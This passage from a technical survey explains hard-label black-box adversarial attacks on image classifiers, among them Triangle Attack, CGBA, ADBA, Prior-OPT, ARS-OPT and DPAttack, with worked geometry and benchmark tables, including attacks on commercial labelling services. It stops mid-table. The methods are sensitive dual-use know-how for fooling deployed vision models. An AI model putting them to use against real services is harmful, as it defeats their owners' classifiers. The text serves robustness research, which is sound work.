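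Many of these ideas are older than adversarial attacks on neural networks. Maho and colleagues point out that people trying to remove digital watermarks faced the same problem from 1997 onwards, with a detector that returned only yes or no. Their attacks on watermarks used binary searches, estimated normals and reduced the number of dimensions, and one from 2007 used random directions, as SurFree does.

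### Tangent Attack changes HopSkipJump's step

In *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021), Ma, Guo and colleagues kept HopSkipJump's estimate of the normal but changed the step that follows it. Suppose the attacker in the worked example knows the normal and steps 2 units from (3, 4). HopSkipJump moves along the normal to (5, 4). The line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (3, 2.4), 3.84 units from the original.

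Tangent Attack draws a semicircle with a radius of 2 around (3, 4) on the adversarial side and finds the line from the original that just touches it. This line touches the semicircle at (3.99, 2.26) and crosses the boundary at (3, 1.70), 3.45 from the original. No other point on the semicircle leads to a closer crossing.

In the full image space, the semicircle becomes a hemisphere with infinitely many tangent lines. Ma and colleagues proved that, for a flat boundary, the best one lies in the plane that contains the original, the current boundary point and the normal. The attacker can calculate it with a formula, without queries. If the tangent point is not adversarial, the attack halves the radius and tries again. For curved boundaries, a second version uses half an ellipse that is narrower along the boundary, so the tangent point lies farther inside the adversarial region.

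The new step helped mainly in targeted attacks. Ma and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks with 1,000 images each, and gave HopSkipJump the same number of probes and the same binary-search precision as their own attack. After 1,000 queries, Tangent Attack's mean L2 distances were 8% to 16% shorter than HopSkipJump's in targeted attacks and 2% to 8% shorter in untargeted ones. After 10,000 queries, the untargeted results differed by about 2% at most, and HopSkipJump did slightly better on ResNet-101.

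### Triangle Attack doesn't return to the boundary

Most earlier attacks run a binary search after each improvement to return to the boundary. *Triangle Attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) omits this search. It requires a sufficiently small adversarial perturbation to exist, but makes no assumption about the boundary's shape.

The original, the current adversarial image and the next candidate form a triangle. Let β be the angle at the original and α the angle at the candidate. By the law of sines,

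new distance = old distance × sin(α + β) / sin α.

The candidate is closer to the original than the current image if β + 2α is more than 180°. When α is 90°, the formula reduces to the old distance times cos β, so the candidate lies on SurFree's circle. Triangle Attack keeps α within 5.7° of 90°, so it searches close to this circle. If the old distance is 5 and β is 45°, the new distance is 3.54 when α is 90°, 3.18 at the largest permitted α and 3.89 at the smallest. The attack increases α after a success and reduces it by a twentieth as much after a failure.

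Triangle Attack also uses fewer queries in each plane than SurFree. It draws a random direction from the lowest 10% of the image's frequencies and tests a turn of about 11° to either side. If both queries fail, it drops the plane. Otherwise, it tries larger turns in a binary search, with a default limit of two rounds. Wang and colleagues found that adding a binary search to return to the boundary lowered the success rate.

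The tests used 200 ImageNet images on ResNet-18, with 1,000 queries per image. The L2 limits in the table correspond to typical changes of about 26, 13 and 2.6 grey levels.

| Attack | L2 ≤ 38.8 | L2 ≤ 19.4 | L2 ≤ 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 84.5% | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 83.0% | 51.0% | 12.5% |
| GeoDA | 99.5% | 90.0% | 30.5% |
| SurFree | 98.5% | 87.0% | 36.0% |
| Triangle Attack | 100.0% | 94.0% | 51.5% |
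| Triangle Attack in pixel space | 39.5% | 17.5% | 3.0% |

The last row comes from a separate test of Triangle Attack in pixel space instead of the low-frequency space. It did far worse there than HopSkipJump, so its lead depends on the low-frequency space as well as on the triangles.

The attack also stops improving early. With 10,000 queries, it succeeded on no more than about 60% of the images at the tightest limit. A likely reason is that it never tests a turn of less than about 11°. Turns this large often work when the perturbation is far from the shortest one, but near the shortest one they usually lead out of the adversarial region. Wang and colleagues suggest using Triangle Attack only for the first 2,000 queries and then estimating normals as QEBA does. This combination reached a 95% success rate at the tightest limit with 7,000 queries, while the best of the other attacks reached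 92% with 9,000.

### CGBA combines the normal with the semicircle

In *CGBA* (curvature-aware geometric black-box attack, 2023), Reza, Rahmati and colleagues estimated the normal at the current boundary point and used it as the second direction of the plane. The attack then runs the semicircle search in this plane. No point on the semicircle is farther from the original than the current boundary point, so a poor estimate wastes queries but can't make the perturbation longer.

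GeoDA follows the estimated normal in a straight line from the original and ignores the current direction. Suppose the current perturbation is ten times as long as necessary (c = 0.1), and the estimate has a cosine of 0.04 with the true normal. On a flat boundary, GeoDA's line would give a perturbation 25 times as long as necessary. CGBA would combine both directions and give one about 9.3 times as long as necessary.

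The same calculation suggests that CGBA should use queries more efficiently than SurFree. If both attacks search an n-dimensional space that contains the normal, each of SurFree's random directions adds about 1/n to the squared cosine and takes several queries to search. Each of CGBA's probes adds about 0.64/n and takes one query.

Reza and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against ResNet-50, and the table gives the median L2 distances. CGBA-H is a version of CGBA for strongly curved boundaries.

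| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 |

CGBA and CGBA-H were only slightly ahead of Triangle Attack after 1,000 queries, but Triangle Attack improved little after that. *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* (2024) describes Triangle Attack as better than GeoDA and SurFree. In Reza and colleagues' tests, it was better than both after 1,000 queries on three of four networks, but not on VGG-16. By 2,500 queries, SurFree had overtaken Triangle Attack on all four.

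CGBA's lead at 1,000 queries also depends on its settings. It drew its probes from a low-frequency space with 9,408 dimensions. In a smaller test with 100 images, Reza and colleagues varied this number for both CGBA and SurFree. With 84,672 dimensions, SurFree was ahead after 1,000 queries, at 8.93 against 10.49. With 9,408, CGBA was far ahead, at 5.29 against 9.88, because the smaller space helped CGBA but not SurFree. On CIFAR-10, where all the attacks searched the full space, CGBA's median after 1,000 queries was 0.409 on one network, against 0.428 for SurFree and 0.531 for HopSkipJump. SurFree was slightly ahead on another network.

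### What happens when the boundary curves

Gentle curvature has little effect on how close the semicircle search gets to the original. Suppose the boundary in the worked example is the curve x = 2 + y²/16, which also passes through (3, 4). Its nearest point is now (2, 0), 2 units from the original. The circle crosses the curve 2.06 units from the original, so the search ends only 3% farther away than the nearest point.

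SurFree has an optional correction for such boundaries. It finds another boundary point halfway between the old and new angles, fits a parabola to the three distances, and searches in the direction where the parabola is lowest. This takes two more binary searches per plane. In a test on MNIST, these extra searches slowed the attack more than the correction helped.

CGBA does less well when the adversarial region is narrow. Suppose the region is a disc of radius 1 centred at (4, 4), so that (3, 4) is again a boundary point. The circle soon leaves the disc, and CGBA stops there, 4.84 units from the original, although the nearest point of the disc is 4.66 units away.

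CGBA-H starts with the angle between the current direction and the estimated normal, which is 53.1° here if the estimate is exact. It halves this angle until the corresponding point on the circle is adversarial. The point at 26.6° lies outside the disc, but the one at 13.3° is inside, at a distance of 4.87. CGBA-H then runs a binary search from that point straight towards the original and reaches the boundary at a distance of 4.77, making about 40% more progress than CGBA.

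Reza and colleagues designed this version for targeted attacks because the region of a single class is often narrow. They plotted the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks and found it nearly flat in the untargeted attacks but strongly curved in the targeted ones. Ma and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that the boundary is smoother in targeted attacks, to explain why Tangent Attack's flat version did better there. Ten plots are a small sample, but they show the boundary directly, whereas Ma and colleagues inferred its shape from how well their attacks performed.

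The results for targeted attacks on ResNet-50 are also consistent with the plots. The comparison included AHA, an attack that uses the average of its earlier queries to sample new ones. Distances are again median L2 distances for 1,000 image pairs.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 63.09 | 31.94 | 7.87 |
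| AHA | 56.55 | 23.04 | 8.23 |
| CGBA | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

CGBA was the worst of the five after 1,000 queries but second best after 20,000. Reza and colleagues explain that the boundary looks flatter from the original once the attack is close to the original. Even CGBA-H's distance of 56 after 1,000 queries corresponds to a typical change of about 37 grey levels, so 1,000 queries were still far too few for an inconspicuous targeted attack.

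A better starting image also saves queries early in a targeted attack. When the attack started from one random image of the target class, its first boundary point was about 85 units from the original image after 20 queries. Reza and colleagues also tried 50 images of the class, using the same one-query check as RayS to skip directions in which the boundary was no closer. This reduced the distance to below 55 with about 110 extra queries. CGBA-H reached roughly the same distance with 1,000 queries from a single random start.

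### Bayesian optimisation with a fixed size limit

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* introduced an attack for budgets of up to 1,000 queries. The attacker sets a limit on perturbation size in advance and, without following the boundary, tests perturbations within that limit until one changes the label.

The attack chooses these tests by Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems where the number of tests must be kept small. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results so far. For each untested perturbation, this model gives a predicted result and its uncertainty, and the attack then tests the perturbation with the largest expected improvement.

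This works poorly with many dimensions, so the attack describes each perturbation by a small colour grid with 5 to 18 entries per side. The largest grid has 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 numbers. For the L2 norm, the numbers set the strengths of low-frequency waves. For the L∞ norm, they form a coarse image that the attack enlarges to full size.

All unsuccessful queries return the same value, −1, so the Gaussian process has no data on which failures came closer to the boundary. It mainly steers the attacker away from perturbations similar to those that have already failed. The attack is therefore close to a well-spread random search among coarse patterns.

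The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 1,000 queries per image and three L2 limits.

| Attack | L2 ≤ 5 | L2 ≤ 10 | L2 ≤ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 7.0% | 14.8% | 28.4% |
| Sign-OPT | 13.7% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| Sign-OPT with low frequencies | 14.0% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 20.1% | 37.2% | 66.7% |

Restricting Sign-OPT to low frequencies closed about half of its gap to the Bayesian attack at the loosest limit but made almost no difference at the tightest. When the Bayesian attack used random patterns instead of low frequencies, it succeeded on only 33.3% of the images at the loosest limit. The Bayesian attack's grid size was tuned on a separate set of images, while the other attacks ran with their suggested settings.

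The reported query counts overstate the reduction because they leave out failures. At the loosest limit, the Bayesian attack used an average of 55 queries and Sign-OPT used 858, a factor of 16. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the averages are about 370 and 938, a factor of 2.5.

Attacks that follow the boundary soon did better than the Bayesian attack. In Wang and colleagues' test on ResNet-18, the Bayesian attack succeeded on 94.5%, 74.0% and 16.0% of the images at their three limits, ahead of HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT but behind GeoDA, SurFree and Triangle Attack.

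### DeltaBound asks for a minimum improvement

Rossi (2022), in *DeltaBound Attack*, returned to the ray distance that Sign-OPT minimises. Sign-OPT uses a single query to check whether this distance is shorter in a new direction, while DeltaBound uses one to check whether it is shorter by at least a set percentage. If the current distance is 5 and the required improvement is 2.5%, the attack queries the new direction at 4.875. It keeps the direction if the image is adversarial and discards it otherwise, so small improvements don't trigger a binary search, which would take many more queries.

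With the default settings, the required improvement falls from about 2.5% at the start to about 0.6% after 1,000 attempts. When a direction passes, DeltaBound measures the new distance only roughly. It uses the recorded sizes of its earlier improvements to estimate which distance has an even chance of being adversarial, and queries that distance. This gets more information from each query than always testing the midpoint, because most improvements are small.

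Rossi compared the mean L2 distances of untargeted attacks after 1,000 queries, using 100 to 150 images per dataset. The robust CIFAR-10 network had been trained to resist adversarial images.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 4.95 | 4.55 | 8.97 | 34.22 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.30 | 0.72 | 3.77 | 10.70 |
| SurFree | 1.63 | 0.68 | 3.71 | 6.73 |
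| DeltaBound | 1.19 | 0.72 | 2.84 | 8.15 |

DeltaBound did best on MNIST and the robust network, while SurFree did best on ImageNet and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The last three attacks are too close to rank on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, because doubling DeltaBound's required improvement there increased its distance from 0.72 to 0.88, which is more than the gap between any two of them. Rossi also chose the share of frequencies separately for each network, using 90% for ordinary CIFAR-10 and 10% for the others.

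DeltaBound can also attack models that don't classify images. Rossi tested six kinds of model on a medical dataset with 30 measurements per case and allowed 500 queries. DeltaBound found smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump on all six. The difference was only about 5% for logistic regression, whose boundary is flat, but for a random forest the mean distance was 0.19 with DeltaBound and 0.62 with HopSkipJump. A random forest combines many decision trees, so its boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at right angles, and the normal at one point is little help in predicting where the boundary goes from there.

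## 2024 to 2026: better starting directions, surrogate models and faster convergence

DeltaBound saved queries by measuring each improved ray distance only roughly. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) showed in *ADBA* that an attacker can choose between two directions without measuring either distance. Their attack uses only the model's labels, while most later attacks also use outside information, such as gradients from surrogate models, frequency statistics of the original image, or photographs of the target class. The number of queries saved depends on how well this information fits the attacked model.

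### ADBA compares two directions at the same distance

ADBA builds on RayS, which flips blocks of signs and uses about ten queries on a binary search whenever it accepts a flip. ADBA replaces the binary search with a comparison between two flips.

1. **Make two candidates.** Flip one block of the current best direction to get one candidate, and flip the neighbouring block instead to get the other.
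2. **Query both** at the best distance found so far. If neither image is adversarial, drop both candidates.
3. **Keep the winner** if exactly one image is adversarial, because the boundary is closer in that direction.
4. **Change the distance** if both are adversarial. Try a shorter distance, and if neither image is adversarial there, a longer one, until exactly one is.

ADBA uses the distance at which only the winner was adversarial as the new best distance. Suppose the best distance so far is 0.4, and the two candidates reach the boundary at 0.31 and 0.24. Both are adversarial at 0.4, neither is at 0.2, and only the second is at 0.3. After these six queries, ADBA keeps the second candidate and records 0.3 as the new best distance. Measuring both boundary distances by binary search would have taken about 20 queries.

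The number of queries depends on the choice of trial distance. If each candidate has a probability a of being adversarial at that distance, and the two are independent, exactly one is adversarial with probability

2a(1 − a).

A trial is most likely to separate the candidates when a is 1/2, so the best trial distance is the median of the distribution of ray distances. At that distance, each trial has an even chance of separating them, so separating them takes two trials, or four queries, on average.

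The basic version of ADBA uses the midpoint of the remaining interval. A second version, ADBA-md, uses the median of a curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to measured ray distances. Most successful flips bring only a small improvement, so this median is at about 73% of the old distance rather than 50%. In the example, ADBA-md would try 0.29 after 0.4 and separate the candidates after four queries. (The paper's pseudocode calculates the new trial distance before narrowing the interval, but the search works only in the opposite order, which the text describes.)

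In experiments, ADBA-md averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair of candidates, and the basic version averaged 4.3 to 4.8. These averages include pairs that took only two queries because neither candidate was an improvement, so they don't directly test the prediction of four.

### How many queries ADBA saves

Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on six models, using 1,000 ImageNet images for each, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. One model, ViT-B/32, is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The table gives the mean number of queries for successful attacks, with the median in brackets.

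| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 470 (295) | 1,244 (721) | 672 (339) | 1,005 (414) |
| ADBA | 237 (119) | 769 (339) | 461 (156) | 768 (221) |
| ADBA-md | 198 (115) | 686 (273) | 418 (149) | 652 (202) |

All three attacks succeeded on at least 97.9% of the images, so failures hardly distort the comparison. ADBA-md needed on average 35% to 58% fewer queries than RayS, depending on which of the six models it attacked. Going from ten queries to four would be a 60% reduction, but it applies only to flips that RayS accepts. Both attacks need one query for each flip they reject. ADBA also keeps only one flip from each pair, even when both would help.

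The basic version achieves most of the saving without the fitted curve, so the gain comes almost entirely from asking the model better questions.

### Prior-OPT measures how useful a surrogate is

Ma and colleagues introduced Prior-OPT in 2025 to improve on Sign-OPT's noisy estimate of the gradient of the distance g(θ). It adds directions from surrogate models to the random directions. The Biased Boundary Attack had already mixed a surrogate's gradient into its random steps, but with a weight chosen by hand. Prior-OPT sets the weight by measuring how much each surrogate direction changes the distance on the attacked model.

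The attacker first finds the distance λ₀ at which the current direction θ crosses the surrogate's own decision boundary. This binary search runs on the surrogate, so it takes no queries to the attacked model. For an untargeted attack, the attacker then computes the gradient of

h(θ, λ₀) = score of the original class − highest score of any other class

at that point, keeping λ₀ fixed. On the boundary, h is zero. If a small turn of θ makes h negative, the surrogate's boundary has moved closer in the new direction, and if it makes h positive, the boundary has moved away. Ma and colleagues prove that the gradient of h is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's ray distance.

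The attacker now has s surrogate directions and q − s random ones. The Gram-Schmidt procedure makes them perpendicular by removing from each direction any part that lies along the earlier ones. Let p₁ to p_s be the resulting surrogate directions and u₁ to u_{q−s} the random ones, all of length 1. The best estimate that the attacker can build from them is the projection of the true gradient onto the subspace they span:

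Σ (∇g · p_i) p_i + Σ (∇g · u_i) u_i.

Each weight is the slope of g along that direction. Measuring every slope by binary search would take as many queries as Opt-Attack does, so Ma and colleagues tried two approximations.

Prior-Sign-OPT replaces each slope with its sign, which takes one query to find. This gives an excellent surrogate direction the same weight as a random one. With q = 200, even a surrogate direction that matched the true gradient exactly would produce an estimate whose cosine with that gradient is only 1/√200, or about 0.07.

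Prior-OPT uses signs only for the random directions and adds them up to form a single direction, v, which it scales to length 1. It then measures the slope along v and along each surrogate direction by binary search:

ĝ = Σ [g(θ + σp_i) − g(θ)]/σ · p_i + [g(θ + σv) − g(θ)]/σ · v,

where σ is small. A surrogate direction that hardly changes the distance on the attacked model gets a weight near zero, and one that points the wrong way gets a negative weight.

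Suppose a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient for an ImageNet image, and q is 200. By Ma and colleagues' formulas, the estimated gradient's cosine with the true gradient is about 0.029 for Sign-OPT, 0.036 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.104 for Prior-OPT. Sign-OPT would need nearly 2,600 trial directions to match Prior-OPT.

### The surrogate has to resemble the attacked model

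Ma and colleagues tested how the number of surrogates affects untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives mean L2 distances for ResNet-101 (a deeper version of ResNet-50) and Swin (a transformer). ResNet-50 was the first surrogate for both.

| Surrogates | ResNet-101, 1,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 queries | Swin, 1,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 37.25 | 4.75 | 86.37 | 9.90 |
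| One | 18.36 | 2.16 | 69.43 | 9.63 |
| Two | 17.37 | 1.98 | 41.15 | 4.90 |
| Five | 15.56 | 1.61 | 37.71 | 2.58 |

Using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate more than halved the distance on ResNet-101, but made almost no difference on Swin after 10,000 queries. Adding ConViT, a transformer like Swin, as a second surrogate halved the distance on Swin. On ViT, another transformer, Prior-OPT with only ResNet-50 had a larger distance than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries (5.20 against 4.57). Adding ConViT reduced it to 3.61.

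In theory, one surrogate improves the estimate for an ImageNet image if its cosine with the true gradient exceeds about 0.002, a threshold no higher than the cosine of a typical random direction. But this comparison assumes that both attacks use the same number of directions, and it ignores the extra binary searches. A low weight limits the damage a poor surrogate does to the estimate, but the attacker has still used queries to find out that it is poor.

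Surrogates helped less in targeted attacks. On ViT, Prior-OPT with two surrogates was at 12.65 after 20,000 queries, behind both Sign-OPT (8.27) and Prior-Sign-OPT with the same surrogates (7.54). One possible reason is that a direction leading to the target class on the attacked model may not lead to it on the surrogate, so the attacker has to compute the surrogate's gradient for a different target class.

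Prior-OPT also made slow early progress when it started from random directions. On ViT, its distance after 1,000 queries was 26.50 with both surrogates. SQBA, a 2024 attack that combines one surrogate's gradient with HopSkipJump's estimate, had reached 12.89 using ConViT. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, starting Prior-OPT from a white-box attack on the surrogate reduced the distance after 1,000 queries from 42.84 to 29.10.

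### ARS-OPT remembers earlier estimates

Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT use each gradient estimate for one step and then discard it. ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, uses each estimate for a step and also adds it to a running total. It adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard way to speed up gradient descent.

ARS-OPT keeps two directions: the current one, θ, and a second one, m, that accumulates the past estimates. Each round has three steps.

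1. **Look ahead.** Combine the two directions: θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm.
2. **Estimate the gradient at θ̃.** Use one query for the sign of each of q random directions, and add them up to form a direction v of length 1. Then measure the slope b of the ray distance along v by binary search.
3. **Update both directions:**

θ ← θ̃ − (1/L̂) · b · v

m ← m − (ζ/α) · k · b · v

Here L̂ is an upper estimate of how quickly the gradient can change, and the formulas for α and ζ come from the convergence analysis. The factor

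k = d / [(2/π)(q − 1) + 1]

makes up for the small share of the gradient that v captures on average. For an ImageNet image and q = 200, k is about 1,180. Each estimate is mostly noise, but the noise in different rounds points in different directions and partly cancels in m, while the components along the true gradient add up.

PARS-OPT is the version with surrogates. It adds their directions to both updates, weighted by measured slopes as in Prior-OPT.

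### What the convergence claim assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the expected gap between the current ray distance and the smallest one shrinks at least as fast as 1/T². For Sign-OPT, they prove a slower rate of (ln T)/T. The 1/T² rate applies to an idealised version of the algorithm and requires the ray distance to be smooth and convex. A convex function's value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points.

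The ray distance can't be convex in general, because it depends on the direction of θ but not on its length. Suppose the boundary is flat and 1 unit away along the first axis. The ray distance is 1 for θ = (1, 0) and 1.41 for θ = (9, 9). Halfway between them, at (5, 4.5), a convex function could be at most their average, 1.21, but the ray distance is 1.35. Convexity also fails near any direction where a smooth ray distance has a nonzero slope, so the theorem doesn't cover the part of the search where the attack can still make progress.

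Even if the assumptions held, the guarantee would require too many queries to be useful. With 200 trial directions per round on an ImageNet image, it ensures that the gap is halved only after about 2,400 rounds, or 470,000 queries. The case for acceleration therefore depends on experiments.

### ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT against 13 other attacks

Xu and colleagues compared their attacks with 13 others on 1,000 ImageNet images. They attacked Swin and Inception-v4, a convolutional network. The table shows mean L2 distances for some of these attacks. "Two surrogates" means Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception for attacks on Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 and ConViT for attacks on Swin. The low-resolution version of ARS-OPT draws its trial directions from 56 × 56 colour patterns, as QEBA-S does.

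| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, untargeted, 2,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 | 27.53 | 25.27 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 | 18.00 | 16.52 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 | 20.00 | 17.17 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 21.44 | 21.45 |
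| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 | 24.02 | 12.99 |
| ARS-OPT, low resolution | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 | 15.37 | 8.31 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 | 17.23 | 12.20 |

Comparing Sign-OPT with plain ARS-OPT comes closest to isolating the effect of acceleration, since neither uses a surrogate or low-resolution patterns. After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT's distance was about half of Sign-OPT's in targeted attacks on Swin, 27% shorter in untargeted attacks on Swin, and 13% shorter in targeted attacks on Inception-v4. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, it was 6% longer. Acceleration can therefore shorten the distance using labels alone, but it does not do so consistently.

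On Inception-v4, low-resolution patterns made a much larger difference than acceleration. QEBA, from 2020, beat low-resolution ARS-OPT in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 but was far behind it on Swin. Xu and colleagues didn't test Sign-OPT with the same patterns, so we can't tell from the table how much of low-resolution ARS-OPT's advantage comes from acceleration.

Surrogates helped most in untargeted attacks with few queries. PARS-OPT with two surrogates had the shortest distances after 2,000 queries on both models. In targeted attacks after 10,000 queries, low-resolution ARS-OPT did better without any surrogate.

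Xu and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. With 10,000 queries and an L2 limit that corresponds to a typical change of eight grey levels, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of the images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, Prior-OPT with two surrogates on 73.4% and PARS-OPT with the same two on 78.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the surrogates. The test didn't include QEBA or low-resolution ARS-OPT, so it doesn't show how much of that improvement simple smooth patterns would have achieved.

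### A better start for budgets under 100 queries

An attacker with fewer than 100 queries can do little to improve a poor starting direction. In 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduced DPAttack, an untargeted attack that derives its starting direction from the original image, without a surrogate model or any queries.

Like SurFree, DPAttack computes the image's frequencies separately for each small block, for example of 8 × 8 pixels. For each frequency in each colour channel, it calculates how much the frequency's strength varies from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same variances, converts it back to pixels, and keeps only the signs. This gives a direction of +1s and −1s in which neighbouring pixels often have the same sign.

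The proposed explanation is that models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary photographs, but the evidence is mixed. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet images, the correlation between variance and sensitivity in the brightness channel was 0.81 for ViT-B/32 but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. The two colour channels had correlations above 0.9 on ResNet-50, but the models reacted much less to noise in those channels than in the brightness channel.

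The direction nevertheless worked well on ResNet-50. Its median L∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise and 0.533 for the all-plus direction from which RayS starts. The usual limit is 0.05, so for many images the distance needs only a small further reduction.

DPAttack improves its starting direction much as ADBA does, by flipping groups of signs and comparing two candidates at a time. RayS and ADBA divide the image into equal blocks, which would cut through the patches of equal sign in this starting direction, so DPAttack treats each unbroken run of equal signs as one unit. With 8 × 8 blocks, this leaves about 11,000 units to search instead of 150,528 coordinates. DPAttack also keeps a candidate that succeeded alone and compares it with later ones.

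The paper proves that the starting direction agrees with the signs of the true gradient more often than chance. The proof assumes that the noise is correlated with a simplified model of the gradient, and that this model is close enough to the true gradient. This explains why a good match would help, but whether a particular network provides that match has to be tested by experiment.

The table shows success rates on 200 images per model with an L∞ limit of 0.05. The CLIP model, ViT-H-14, classified images from ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

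| Attack | ResNet-50, 50 queries | ResNet-50, 100 queries | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | CLIP, 50 queries | CLIP, 100 queries | CLIP, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 5.0% | 13.0% | 51.0% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 7.5% | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 78.5% |

DPAttack's lead over ADBA on ResNet-50 shrinks from 32.5 percentage points at 50 queries to 4 at 1,000. This would be expected if DPAttack's main advantage is its better start, which ADBA can make up for with more queries. On CLIP, the lead is still 17.5 points at 1,000 queries.

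The version of DPAttack in the table uses about 15 queries to choose a block size for each image. With a fixed block size, DPAttack succeeded on 37% of the ResNet-50 images within ten queries, compared with 2% for RayS and 0% for ADBA. The 37% figure is somewhat optimistic because the experiment used the block size with the best average success rate across all query budgets, which an attacker would first have to find using other images.

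DPAttack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services, from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. At the same L∞ limit, its success rates ranged from 75% to 100%, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. ADBA's rates ranged from 33% to 83%.

### Keeping the edges of the target image

A targeted attack usually starts from a photograph of the target class, far from the original image. Swaminathan and Akgün designed the Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) to reduce this distance quickly before switching to CGBA-H.

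TEA relies on the idea that a network recognises an object largely by its edges. It therefore keeps the edges of the target photograph and moves the smoother areas towards the original.

1. **Find the edges.** Apply a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, and blur the result. This gives a mask M that is near 1 at edges and near 0 elsewhere.
2. **Move the whole image.** Change the current image x towards the original x₀ by a step proportional to (1 − M)(x₀ − x). Query the result, and lengthen the step by 10% each time the target label remains. Stop when it disappears.
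3. **Move small patches.** Choose a random patch where the two images still differ strongly and move it in the same way, with less change near its border so that the patch doesn't create new edges. Stop after 25 failures in a row.

Unlike HopSkipJump's probes, every query in these steps tests a real move towards the original.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested TEA on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images against ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and a vision transformer. TEA needed an average of 251 queries across the four models to reduce the L2 distance by 60%, while the next-fastest attack, AHA, needed 845. On ResNet-50, TEA's median distance after 400 queries was 48.8, while the best of the four other attacks reached 67.1.

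A distance of 48.8 still corresponds to a typical change of about 32 grey levels, so TEA's adversarial image is a better starting point but is still visibly altered. TEA's advantage comes from using knowledge about images, not from extracting more information from each label.

### GuidedRay looks for a direction that reaches the target

Targeted L∞ attacks that search only directions of +1s and −1s have an additional problem. The attacker can take the difference between a target photograph and the original and keep only its signs, but a ray from the original in this direction no longer passes through the photograph, so it may never reach the target class.

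*GuidedRay*, from September 2026, measured how often this happens. On ImageNet, with the convolutional network DenseNet-121, only 10.1% of such directions reached the target class at any distance, compared with 0.5% for photographs of other classes. A target photograph is therefore a useful guide, but the attacker needs many attempts.

These attempts should also differ from one another. On CIFAR-10, directions from slightly altered target images succeeded about as often as directions from strongly altered ones (38.1% compared with 40.3%). But a set of 200 slightly altered images included at least one success in only 73% of trials, compared with 98% for strongly altered ones. Similar directions tend to succeed or fail together, so trying more of them adds little.

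GuidedRay therefore alters the target photograph at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It turns each altered image x* into a direction of signs s and makes one query at

x₀ + r · s, with r = ‖x* − x₀‖ / √d.

This point and the altered image are at the same L2 distance from the original. If the model returns the target label, GuidedRay finds the boundary along this ray and improves the direction with RayS. Otherwise, it discards the candidate. The ray might still reach the target class at another distance, but testing more distances would leave fewer queries for new candidates.

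The experiments used 1,000 images per dataset and tested only convolutional networks. The L∞ limits were 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2, or 51 grey levels, for ImageNet. Bounce, one of the other attacks, estimates the boundary's normal, as HopSkipJump does.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
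| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
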